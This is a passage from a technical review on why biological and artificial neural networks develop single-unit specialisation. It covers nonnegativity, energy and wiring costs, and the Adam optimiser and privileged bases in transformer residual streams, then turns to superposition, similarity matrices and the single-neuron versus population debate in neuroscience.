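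This division disappeared in networks whose activation function allowed negative activity, which would be expected if a weight's sign has a stable meaning only when activity cannot change sign. Ramos-Traslosheros and Ponce also recorded from three visual areas in monkeys and found that clearing the background around a neuron's preferred feature increased the neuron's response. This fits the idea that inhibition carries information about context. Their findings concern implementation, specifically how networks divide features among positive and negative connections.

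### Weights that cannot be negative

Units in a ReLU network normally have nonnegative activity, but their connections can have positive or negative weights. Requiring the weights to be nonnegative too makes every connection excitatory. This is stricter than Dale's law, which allows inhibitory units.

That stricter constraint can make some computations impossible. If all the weights from input to output are nonnegative and the units are ReLUs, raising an input can never lower the output. Such a network cannot compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1, because the output would have to rise when the first input is switched on and fall when the second is switched on too. If the final readout can have negative weights, the network can compute XOR as ReLU(p + q) − 2 ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the inputs.

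*Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* (2025) tests a network of this second kind, with three layers of 500 ReLU units between the stimulus and the readout. After each update, negative weights leading into those three layers were set to zero, while readout weights could take either sign. The main task was to sort each list of 50 noisy numbers into one of 100 classes by its average.

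The trained network classified 99.6 per cent of new examples correctly. On average, about 226 units remained active in the first layer, 153 in the second and 499 in the third. The paper calls this shape, narrowest in the middle, a bow tie and compares it with the visual pathway, where signals from the retina pass through a small relay in the thalamus before spreading across the cortex. Networks without the constraint were slightly more accurate and more densely connected, and did not form a bow tie. The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of an active unit, so the ranking of the layers by number of active units is more reliable than the exact counts.

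Its explanation is that nonnegative weights amplify the error signals that travel backwards during training and suppress activity in the middle layer. The initial weights are drawn evenly between 0.01 and 0.2, so if 500 units each send a signal of 1, the weighted total is about 52. With random signs, the signals would mostly cancel, leaving a total with a typical magnitude between 2 and 3. Large error signals can push a ReLU unit's bias so low that the unit never fires and no longer receives an error signal that could revive it. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from units that training switched off by accident, rather than from the network learning a compact code.

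Both kinds of network had nonnegative activity, so nonnegative firing alone cannot explain the bow tie. The bow tie is a pattern in how many units each layer uses, which is a matter of implementation. Every class in the main task depends on a single average, which the constrained and unconstrained networks may well compute in the same way.

### The length of the wires

Long axons take up space and energy. A network can include this cost if each unit has a position and the loss includes a penalty such as

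λ Σ_ij d_ij |W_ij|,

where d_ij is the distance between units i and j. Ordinary weight penalties ignore position. Relabelling the units of a recurrent network rearranges the entries of W but leaves their sum of squares unchanged. The distances belong to the positions rather than the units, so moving a unit along with its connections changes which weights have to span which distances.

Suppose that four units, A, B, C and D, occupy positions 1 to 4 on a line, and the task needs a connection of strength 1 between A and B and another between C and D. The total wiring penalty is 2 for the order ABCD, but 4 for ACBD and ACDB. All 24 possible orders give networks that compute the same thing, but the penalty is 2 for the eight orders that keep both pairs adjacent and 4 for the other 16. The penalty therefore removes most of the permutation symmetry, although A and B can still swap positions without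 changing it.

Neurons with similar tuning often exchange signals or share inputs, so shortening the wiring tends to bring them together. Whittington and Dorrell cite models of the visual system by Margalit and colleagues (2024) and by Doshi and Konkle (2023), in which constraints of this kind produce realistic maps across the cortical surface. They also cite Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), who used wiring length to explain pinwheels, places in visual cortex where neurons that prefer different edge orientations are arranged around a point. These maps are evidence about implementation, because they describe where neurons with a given tuning lie, and a network could keep its algorithm while its units changed places.

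A wiring cost could also determine which algorithm a network learns, because it penalizes the use of some inputs more than others. In the XOR task with a hint, suppose the hint comes from further away than the other two inputs, so each squared weight from it adds c times as much to the total cost. This has the same effect on the total cost as shrinking the hint from Δ to Δ/√c, so the threshold between the two solutions moves from √(2/3) to √(2c/3). With a hint of size 1 and equal distances, the two-unit solution has a cost of 4 and the four-unit solution 4.62. If weights from the hint are penalized twice as much, the two-unit solution has a cost of 5.66 and the four-unit solution 5.06. The lowest-cost network now compares the original inputs instead of relying on the hint alone, even though the task is the same.

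## Whether the argument holds for transformers

Transformers have no spikes or axons, but Whittington and Dorrell think their approach brings neuroscience closer to mechanistic interpretability. They say that nonnegativity and energy efficiency make artificial networks easier to interpret. That may be true of networks with these constraints, but ordinary transformers need not satisfy them.

The table below lists the assumptions that *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* states for the energy argument. The paper gives ReLU as the usual machine-learning counterpart of nonnegativity, and weight decay as that of weight cost.

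These assumptions could apply to the units in two parts of a transformer. One is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which follows the attention step in each layer and processes each token (a word or piece of a word) separately. It multiplies its input by a table of weights, applies an activation function to each unit, and multiplies the result by a second table. The other is the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer takes as input and adds to.

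| Assumption | MLP units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | Depends on the activation function | False |
| Training penalises activity | Usually false | Usually false |
| Training penalises weights | Usually true | Usually true |
| A linear readout recovers every variable | The readout is linear, but recovery need not be exact | The same, apart from a normalisation step |
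| There are more units than variables | Probably false | Probably false |

### Activity below zero

Open-weight models use several activation functions. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which multiplies a unit's summed input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU resembles a smoothed ReLU, but it dips to about −0.17 when x is near −0.75. A minimum of −0.17 instead of zero would change the energy argument only slightly.

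Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 use gated units, whose activity can be far below zero. A gated unit computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activity is φ(g) × u. In Llama and Qwen, φ(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which never falls below about −0.28, but u can take any value. If g is 2 and u is −3, the activity is about −5.3. Reversing the signs of the weights that produce u and of the unit's outgoing weights changes the activity to about 5.3 and leaves the layer's output the same. Positive and negative activity are therefore interchangeable, and a gated unit needs no baseline to represent a variable that can be positive or negative.

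Gated units still form a privileged basis, because the network multiplies φ(g) by u separately for each unit and a rotation would change the result. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the link between activation functions and privileged directions. It introduced activation functions that privilege directions other than the individual units, and after training, the networks' activities clustered only around those directions. But in the energy theorems, the penalty for mixing comes from the baseline, so a privileged basis alone does not create one.

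### No price on activity

Whittington and colleagues observe that machine learning penalises weights more often than activities. Weight decay cannot replace an activity penalty. Without the activity penalty, their own networks went back to mixing variables.

A ReLU may have little effect if training does not penalise activity. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with hidden ReLU units to reproduce their inputs, without such a penalty. When the hidden units had biases, training made the biases positive, so the units stayed above zero and behaved linearly. Without biases, networks with enough inputs approximated a bias by averaging over many inputs. The energy argument treats this baseline activity as wasteful, but it arose here because nothing penalised it. To avoid this linear behaviour, Elhage and colleagues also studied a task that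 requires the ReLU, computing absolute values.

Language models are trained to predict the next token, which doesn't require exact recovery of any variable, so a model can represent a rare variable badly or ignore it. The theorems that require perfect reconstruction therefore don't apply directly, although Dorrell and colleagues' later version, which weighs errors against energy, comes closer to this case.

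### The residual stream

Leaving out attention and normalisation, one layer changes the residual stream h as follows:

h_new = h + W_out f(W_in h).

The activation function f acts on the MLP's units, not on the coordinates of the residual stream h. If we rotate the stream by R and replace W_in with W_in Rᵀ and W_out with R W_out, the units receive the same input as before, and the new stream is R h_new. If we rotate every layer, the input embedding and the final readout in the same way, the model computes the same function.

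The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream can be positive or negative, and the architecture gives no reason for any one of them to have its own meaning. The residual stream therefore has the rotational symmetry that nonnegativity breaks in brains.

LayerNorm, a common component that rescales the stream before each layer uses it, is a small exception. It subtracts the average of the coordinates and then scales each coordinate separately. Subtracting the average from (3, 4) gives (−0.5, 0.5). The vector (5, 0) is a rotation of (3, 4), but subtracting its average gives (2.5, −2.5), which is five times as long. RMSNorm with a single scale avoids this problem because it only divides the vector by its root mean square, which is the same for both vectors.

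### Axes that appear during training

Nevertheless, Tim Dettmers found that in trained transformers, some coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had values above 6 or below −6.

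The researchers measured the effect with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. It is 3 for a bell curve and about 25 for a list of 99 values of ±1 and one value of 10. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of the residual stream should roughly follow a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the activations.

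They then tested three possible causes:

- **LayerNorm.** Replacing it with a version of RMSNorm that treats all directions alike did not remove the large values.
- **Rounding during use.** Rotating the weights of a trained model changed its loss by less than changing the random start did, so the model did not depend on its original axes.
- **Rounding during training.** The researchers built fixed random rotations into models at every point where a layer read from or wrote to the stream. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

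In one version of the last experiment, all layers shared one rotation, and the large values reappeared in the coordinates that the layers used for their computations. In the other, each read and write had its own rotation, and the large values nearly disappeared. The large values therefore seem to arise when many layers store their weights in the same coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimiser was the cause but didn't test it directly.

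Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, but Adam's first step moves both equally. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees before the step and rotate them back afterwards, Adam moves only the first weight. Ordinary gradient descent takes the same step in either set of coordinates.

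Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, made the missing comparison between optimizers by training the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose past 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the large values, but it comes from a forum post about one very small model.

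*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports the same conclusion at a larger scale. It found that large learning rates, adapted separately for each weight, are crucial to producing these values. Optimisers that do not treat each weight separately reduced them, as did removing normalisation layers, and these remedies worked in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Normalisation can therefore contribute, even though Elhage and colleagues ruled out LayerNorm's preference for particular axes as the cause.

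The choice of optimiser is changing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that developers trained GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 with Muon, which adjusts each hidden weight matrix as a whole. Rotating the residual stream rotates Muon's idealised update too, so Muon should not single out axes the way Adam does. Models trained with Muon would be a good test of the explanation, particularly if their developers also used it for the embeddings.

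### Whether the axes carry meaning

A coordinate can be large without representing anything in particular. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the coordinates of 12 language models match other things better than random directions do. They excluded some tokens whose extremely large activities had inflated the results.

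Researchers used one set of sentences to match each unit in a second model to the most similar coordinate in the first, then measured the correlation between each pair on new sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the first model's activities. Rotation preserves all distances between activity patterns, so the correlation could drop only if the original axes had a special role.

| Compared with | Original axes | Random rotation |
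|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, second set of sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The brain responses came from people reading the same sentences during fMRI, a scan that tracks changes in blood oxygen. The drops were small, but they occurred in every pair of models and, on average, for every model in both brain experiments. The original axes also matched properties such as grammatical correctness and a word's emotional tone better than random axes did.

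An optimised rotation of the axes matched other models and language properties far better than the original axes did, and matched brain responses somewhat better. A single rotation worked for all 16 language tasks at once, so the original axes could have matched these properties much more closely than they did. But 16 tasks are too few to tell whether one set of axes could match everything the models represent.

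De Varda and colleagues then followed Pythia models through training. At the start, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 and was not statistically significant. By the end it averaged 0.014, with the largest increase late in training. Most of the advantage therefore comes from training. The effect also appeared in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention.

Biology may still offer a partial parallel. De Varda and colleagues suggest that, because Adam updates each parameter separately, a residual coordinate could come to receive most of its input from a few MLP units and inherit their tuning. The privileged basis would then originate in activation functions that act on single units, and Adam would carry it into the residual stream. The team did not test this explanation, which would not require nonnegative activity or an energy cost. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues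 that a task's constraints can produce privileged axes, but de Varda and colleagues note that the theoretical result for single units depends on an activation function acting on each unit. That result therefore does not predict privileged axes in the residual stream.

### Specialised units in vision networks

In vision transformers, too, units can specialise without an activation function at the layer's output. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, used the activities of several networks to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs. They kept only the units that contributed most to the prediction, refitted the model, and compared the result with those from randomly rotated activities and from principal components.

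In some of the transformers, a small group of units predicted the responses about as well as the same number of principal components, and better than randomly rotated ones. Among transformers with the same architecture, those trained to match images with captions, or trained on images without labels, had more specialised units than those trained to classify labelled images.

Robinson and Bonner conclude that specialisation depends on training and not strictly on architecture. They suggest that learning rules that act on each weight separately could also produce specialised neurons in brains. This would offer an alternative to the explanation based on nonnegativity and energy, and give plasticity rules a larger role in shaping single neurons than Whittington and Dorrell expect. The comparison covers only one person, and it doesn't test different optimisers or isolate which property of the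 training matters.

Networks with ReLU-like units show stronger effects. The conference abstract *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between people, between convolutional networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. It also reports that these axes require fewer active neurons and less wiring to later neurons. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes in sensory cortex and convolutional networks come much closer to the best possible match than those in language models. This fits the energy argument, but language and vision models differ in many ways besides their activation functions.

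In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to change the axes directly by training 180 convolutional networks to classify small images while making one layer's units either more or less like those of a reference network. In every layer they tested, the networks with more similar units were more accurate. The researchers attribute this to constraints such as ReLU-like activation functions. However, their similarity measure also depended on the activity of the population as a whole, so making a layer less similar may also have removed useful information. Repeating the experiment with different activation functions would test their explanation better.

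### Two features in one dimension

The energy theorems also assume that there are enough units for every variable to have its own. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied what happens when there are not. They call the variables features, and assume that most are sparse. In their basic model, a table W compresses the features x into a smaller number of dimensions, and the same table recovers them:

h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

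Rotating h has no effect on x′, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. The compressed activity therefore has no privileged basis, like the residual stream.

Take two features and one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The stored value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁):

| Features | Stored value | Output without ReLU | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, 0 |
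| 0, 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.2, 0 |

When one of the two features is active, it pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. The method fails only when both features are active. It is the reverse of an ON and OFF pair, in which two units together represent one variable.

Suppose the two features are each active with probability p, independently of each other, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. Storing both in opposite directions gives a total mean squared error of p²/3. Storing only the first, and always guessing the average for the second, gives p/3 − p²/4. For equally important features, sharing the dimension is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without.

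This is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues compared the same two solutions, along with storing only the second feature, and trained networks to check the predictions. In both the theory and the trained networks, the solution changed abruptly as the features' sparsity and relative importance varied. With five features in two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important when features were always active. It stored four, in two opposite pairs, when each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five when each was zero 90 per cent of the time.

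Without the ReLU, superposition never helps. The ReLU makes it useful by removing interference between features at the output, while the stored values can still be negative. In the energy argument, however, the hidden units themselves must be nonnegative, which discourages mixing because mixing then takes more energy. So a ReLU can encourage or discourage mixing, depending on where it acts.

### When features outnumber units

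If each unit can depend on only one feature, a layer cannot represent more features than it has units. When there are more features than units, a modular code has to leave some out, so it may no longer represent the same information as a non-modular code.

The two-feature example shows how this changes the energy argument. Suppose that the hidden unit cannot be negative. It can still store both features if it has a baseline of 1, so that h = 1 + x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h − 1) and ReLU(1 − h). But the unit is then active even when both features are absent, which is most of the time. With p = 0.1 and these weights, the possible codes compare as follows:

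| Code | Mean squared error | Mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, one feature each | 0 | 0.07 |
| One unit, both features | 0.003 | 1.06 |
| One unit, first feature only | 0.031 | 0.03 |

With two units available, the modular code has less error and less activity than the mixed unit, so it is better whatever the penalty on activity. With only one unit, the modular code loses a feature, so it is better only when the penalty is above about 0.027 per unit of squared activity. Below that, the mixed code is better.

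Elhage and colleagues' networks with hidden ReLU units and no penalty on activity fit this pattern. They gave ten features of decreasing importance to five units, trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity, and examined the one with the lowest loss at each level. When features were active at least half the time, every unit represented a single feature. At 20 to 50 per cent, three features had their own units and three more shared the other two. At 5 to 8 per cent, every unit represented more than one feature. On the absolute-value task, with 100 features and 40 units, the units again shifted from representing single features to representing several as the features became sparser.

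Adding a penalty on the sum of absolute hidden activities removed superposition from the toy models but raised their loss. According to Elhage and colleagues, part of the effect is that the penalty eliminates features below some level of importance. This is the same trade-off as in the example.

The range of the data also affects superposition. When two features never occur together, the toy models tend to store them in opposite directions, where they cause no error. They tend to use perpendicular directions for features that often occur together. In the range theorem, missing combinations also favour mixing, but the reason is that the unit can then have a lower baseline.

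The two-feature results are derived with algebra, and Elhage and colleagues measured the rest in small networks. They infer that language models have more features than units because the models encode information about an enormous number of rare things, and because many MLP units respond to several unrelated features. Both observations fit superposition, but neither provides a count of a model's features, and MLP units could also mix features for other reasons, such as the lack of a penalty on activity.

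Brains and transformers may differ because their resource use depends on different things. A standard transformer computes every MLP unit for every token, whether or not the unit ends up active, so adding units takes more computation but keeping them active does not. A brain uses energy for each spike, so it can save energy by having many neurons that are usually silent. Elhage and colleagues considered an artificial network that would compute only active units. Splitting a mixed unit into several dedicated ones would then take no extra computation, and their preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition would not be optimal, although it came close for very sparse features. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by using only some blocks of units for each token, and Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition.

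## When single-unit responses reveal the algorithm

The theories described so far start from a task and a set of constraints, and predict how single units should respond. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers usually need to infer in the opposite direction, from the measured responses of units in an animal or a trained network to the algorithm that produced them. A theory that predicts the responses correctly doesn't establish which algorithm produced them, because other algorithms might lead to the same responses.

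### One function, many representations

Networks that compute the same function can have very different internal activity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies linear networks with one hidden layer, which turn an input x into hidden activity W₁x and then into an output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix B, replacing W₁ with BW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. B can stretch the hidden activity as well as rotate it.

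Suppose a network with two hidden units has to reproduce two numbers, and each unit carries one of them. The table compares the hidden activity for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) in three such networks:

| Weights into the two units | Weights out | Cosine between the two patterns | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 0.88 | 8.5 |
| 0.5, 2 | 2, 0.5 | −0.88 | 8.5 |

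All three networks compute the same function, but in their hidden activity the two inputs look unrelated, nearly the same or nearly opposite, depending on the network. Braun and colleagues gave a more extreme example. For a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy, they found weights that solved the task perfectly even though the hidden activities, plotted as points, formed a picture of an elephant. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the function but not the hidden activity.

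A weight penalty removes most of this freedom. Of the networks in the table, only the first has the smallest possible penalty. Braun and colleagues proved that all linear networks with the smallest total of squared weights share one similarity matrix, which contains the dot products between the hidden activities for every pair of inputs, so their hidden activities can differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the hierarchy task, the hidden activities still looked unstructured when plotted, but their similarity matrix reflected the hierarchy.

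Unreliable synapses can have the same effect as a penalty. Random changes in the readout weights do more damage when hidden activity is large, and random changes in the input weights do more damage when the readout weights are large. For suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X is the table of all inputs. This is the squared activity plus the squared readout weights, the same quantity that the energy argument minimises. A brain might therefore have the predicted code because its synapses are noisy, and not because spikes are expensive. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does a requirement to do well on new data.

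The similarity matrix also depends on what the penalty covers. If the penalty covers activity and readout weights, the matrix reflects only the required outputs. If it covers all the weights but not activity, as weight decay does, the matrix blends the similarities of the inputs with those of the outputs. A brain and an artificial network could therefore compute the same function, both minimize their penalties, and still have different similarity matrices.

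This is a problem for researchers who compare networks with brains by testing how well one system's activity linearly predicts the other's. In Braun and colleagues' simulations, this score depended mainly on which constraints each network satisfied, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks without a penalty on their hidden layer also carried information irrelevant to the task. They predicted the activity of penalized networks well, even ones that computed a different function, but the penalized networks predicted their activity badly.

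Nonlinear networks have this freedom too. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. Its similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. They then altered the weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how the network classified any training image. So ordinary training can produce an orderly representation, but a network can classify the training images just as well without one.

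These results show that linear networks can compute the same function with different representations. That is not quite the same as showing that they can use different algorithms, because they all multiply by one matrix and then by another, which leaves little room for the algorithm to vary. Still, the results show that a researcher who knows only what a network computes can't assume that its activity will reveal how it does so.

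### Working with the similarity matrix

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues extend the link between function and representation to a wider family of problems, some of them nonlinear. They optimise the similarity matrix directly. Its entry for data points i and j is

Q_ij = z_i · z_j,

where z_i is the population's activity for data point i. The diagonal entries are squared activities, so their average is the activity cost.

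A problem is convex if averaging any two permitted solutions gives another permitted solution, with a loss no higher than the average of theirs. Optimising the activities themselves is not a convex problem. Suppose neuron 1 represents p and neuron 2 represents q in one code, and the neurons swap roles in another. Averaging the two codes gives both neurons an activity of (p + q)/2, from which no readout can recover p and q. But the two codes have the same similarity matrix, so averaging their matrices gives that same matrix.

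When two codes have different dot-product matrices, the average of those matrices also describes a possible population. One such population consists of the two original populations side by side, with every activity divided by √2. Its dot products are the averages of the original ones, no activity is negative, and its activity cost is the average of the two original costs. Dividing all the readout weights by √2 as well keeps the output correct and makes the sum of squared readout weights the average of the two original sums. The combined population needs as many neurons as the two original populations together, so the argument works only when neurons are plentiful. Dorrell and colleagues assume more neurons than data points.

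Convexity rules out matrices that are only locally best, but two matrices could still tie for best overall. A unique answer requires strict convexity, a slightly stronger property. Convexity also doesn't make the best matrix easy to compute. Even checking whether nonnegative activities could have produced a given matrix is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large matrix.

### Recovering mixed variables

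The first use of this result is for networks that receive only linear mixtures of the source variables, x = As. The range condition for separate codes asked whether the data enclose a certain ellipse. Dorrell and colleagues' version, which they call tight scattering, changes the ellipse according to how much the patterns in A overlap. With the variables centred on zero, the ellipse consists of the points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, with

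F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

Here λ is the strength of the weight penalty, Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables, and D is a diagonal matrix whose entries make the ellipse just reach each variable's lowest value. The best code recovers the variables if and only if the data enclose this ellipse and touch it only where a single variable is at its extreme.

In one example, two independent variables are each uniform between −1 and 1, and their patterns in the data have length 1 and cosine c between them. When the weight penalty is weak, F has ones on its diagonal and 4c/3 elsewhere. At c = 0, the ellipse is a circle inside the square of data. As c grows, the ellipse stretches along one diagonal, reaching the corners of the square at c = 0.75. Above that value, the best code contains mixed units, even though the variables are independent and every combination of their values occurs.

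The threshold follows from comparing the penalties on activity and readout weights. Adding a faint unit that responds to (s₁ + s₂)/√2, with squared strength ε, to a network of separate units raises the activity penalty by (1/3 + 2)ε = 7ε/3, because the unit's variance is 1/3 and its squared baseline is 2. The two patterns overlap, so the extra unit helps to reconstruct both and lowers the weight penalty by about 4(1 + c)ε/3. This reduction is larger than the increase when c is above 0.75. Weakening the weight penalty further doesn't help, because activity then shrinks and the readout weights grow until the two penalties balance again.

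### When nonnegativity fixes the tuning curves

Even when the similarity matrix is unique, the population code can be rotated without changing it. Dorrell and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which nonnegativity removes this freedom too, so that all optimal codes contain the same tuning curves, though possibly in a different order.

Two place cells on a track show how this can succeed or fail. In one pair, each cell has a place where it fires alone. In the other, the fields overlap so much that neither cell ever fires at less than half the rate of its neighbour. The table rotates both pairs by 20 degrees:

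| Animal's position | Separate fields | After rotation | Overlapping fields | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from both fields | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Centre of the first field | 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.34 | 1, 0.5 | 0.77, 0.81 |
| Centre of the second field | 0, 1 | −0.34, 0.94 | 0.5, 1 | 0.13, 1.11 |

The rotation keeps every dot product the same. It would make a firing rate negative for the separate fields, as would any other rotation that mixes the two cells. For the overlapping fields, all firing rates stay nonnegative. The first cell then fires mainly in one field and the second fires strongly in both, so an experimenter would describe the pair differently, although its similarity matrix and energy use are the same.

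In larger populations, tuning is always unique if each neuron is sometimes the only one active. The theorem requires only tight scattering, which is less demanding. Let m be the vector of the neurons' average activities, and let F be any positive definite matrix with diagonal entries m₁², m₂² and so on. The points m + x for which xᵀF⁻¹x = 1 form an ellipsoid around the average that just touches each plane on which one neuron's activity is zero. Tight scattering means that, for at least one F, the convex hull of the activity patterns encloses this ellipsoid, and these zero-activity planes are the only planes through the origin that touch the ellipsoid and have all the data on one side.

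The proof is short. Suppose a rotation creates a new neuron with activity o · z, where o is a list of weights of length 1. The lowest activity of this neuron on the ellipse is o · m − √(oᵀFo), so it can stay nonnegative only if

(o · m)² ≥ oᵀFo.

When we sum this inequality over all the new neurons, the left side is the squared length of m, because rotation preserves length, and the right side is the sum of F's diagonal. These two totals are equal, so each inequality must hold with equality, and each new neuron's activity must fall to exactly zero somewhere on the ellipse. By the second requirement, only the original neurons do this.

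No choice of F works for the overlapping place cells, because the ellipse would have to touch zero activity for one cell at a point where the other is active, and the data contain no such point.

Dorrell and colleagues also applied the test to pairs of grid cells from different modules. The tuning curves were unique unless one grid's frequency was close to a whole multiple of the other's. In that case, a numerical search found a rotation that mixed the two cells without making any activity negative. Sometimes only part of the code is fixed. Several neurons that jointly represent one variable may be free to rotate among themselves, but mixing them with neurons for another variable uses more energy if the extremes of the two variables can occur together. A researcher could then trust the division into groups, but not the tuning of each neuron within a group.

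The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and Dorrell and colleagues only conjecture that it is also necessary. Checking such conditions on a large population is often NP-hard. More fundamentally, the theorem shows that a problem determines the tuning curves of its optimal code, but inferring the algorithm from those curves also requires that rival algorithms would produce different curves. The path-integrating networks described earlier fail this requirement, because their grid cells resembled the brain's while other cells tracked position.

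### Single neurons or populations

Neuroscientists disagree about whether to look for algorithms in single neurons. The older view, the neuron doctrine, treats each neuron as a functional unit with its own preferred feature. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, this view explained early visual cortex well but motor cortex less well, because neurons there responded both to high-level features of a movement, such as its speed, and to low-level ones, such as muscle force. CCN's *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), the outline of a conference debate, calls the two sides Sherringtonian, for explanations based on single neurons, and Hopfieldian, for those based on spaces of population activity.

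Whittington and Dorrell defend single neurons by pointing to cases where they revealed an algorithm, such as dopamine neurons and temporal difference learning. This algorithm learns to predict rewards from the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward received, V the predicted future reward and γ a discount on later rewards. Once a light reliably predicts a drop of juice, δ is positive when the light appears and zero when the juice arrives. If the juice fails to arrive, δ is negative. Many dopamine neurons fire in roughly this pattern. The error is neither a stimulus nor an action, so a neuron that signals it is hard to explain unless the animal uses something like this algorithm.

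But researchers could recognise the pattern only because they already knew the algorithm. The recordings helped them choose among known algorithms, which is easier than working out an unknown one from the same data. The match also isn't perfect, since some dopamine neurons encode salience as well as value.

In Whittington and Dorrell's other example, plots of the main dimensions of population activity look very similar for grid cells and place cells as a rodent explores a room, although the cells differ obviously when recorded one at a time and probably serve different purposes. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the example is "slightly a straw man", because other population analyses, such as comparing activity between rooms, would tell the cells apart. The full similarity matrix would too, because cells in one grid module return to the same activity at places one grid spacing apart, while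 place cells generally do not. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on plots with only a few dimensions than against studying populations.

In *Neural population geometry*, Chung and Abbott (2021) argue for studying populations of neurons. Neurons involved in complex tasks often have mixed selectivity, which makes single tuning curves hard to interpret, whereas the arrangement of the population's activity patterns shows what a later area could easily read out. One of their examples comes from motor cortex. In a circuit that generates its own activity, the current state determines what happens next, so the path of activity cannot cross itself and continue in a different direction. During a cycling task, paths in primary motor cortex stayed much further from such crossings than paths in primary sensory cortex or in the muscles, which suggests that motor cortex helps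 to generate the movement and doesn't merely reflect it. A single neuron could not show this, because its firing rate passes through the same value as it rises and as it falls.

Population geometry can be ambiguous too. Chung and Abbott note that different geometries can make categories equally easy to separate, because smaller variation in activity patterns can compensate for variation in more dimensions. Distances and angles also stay the same under rotation, so they don't show which neuron does what.

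Tuning curves always determine the similarity matrix. When tight scattering holds, the similarity matrix also determines the tuning curves, apart from their order. This removes part of the disagreement, because the two descriptions then contain the same information and a researcher can use whichever makes the algorithm easier to recognise. When tight scattering does not hold, the tuning curves may include details that the optimal solution does not determine.

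*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) proposes using population geometry to study AI systems as well. The approach suits the residual stream of a transformer, where the architecture gives single coordinates no special role, and layers in superposition, where a feature is a direction spanning many units.

### Pure units that look mixed

An incomplete analysis can make a unit look mixed even if it represents a single variable. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* demonstrates this with a variant of its simulation of space and reward. The variant used the same room of nine positions, type of network and biological constraints, but the network had to track where three objects were relative to the animal.

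In 80 per cent of the rooms, the objects' positions were random. In the rest, the first object was one step north-east of the second, which was one step north-east of the third. This made the positions correlated, but every combination could still occur, and the trained network used separate units for each object.

The researchers measured how much information each unit carried about one object when the positions of the other two were known. By this measure, every unit carried information about only one object. They then repeated the analysis as if they did not know the third object existed. The units for the first two objects still seemed informative about only one object each, but those for the third now seemed to carry information about both the others.

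The artefact can resemble nonlinear mixed selectivity. If the lines are equally likely to be anywhere, the third object completes the line 73 per cent of the time when the first two are in line. When they are not, it is equally likely to be in any of the nine positions. A unit that fires for one position of the third object would therefore seem selective for a particular combination of the first two.

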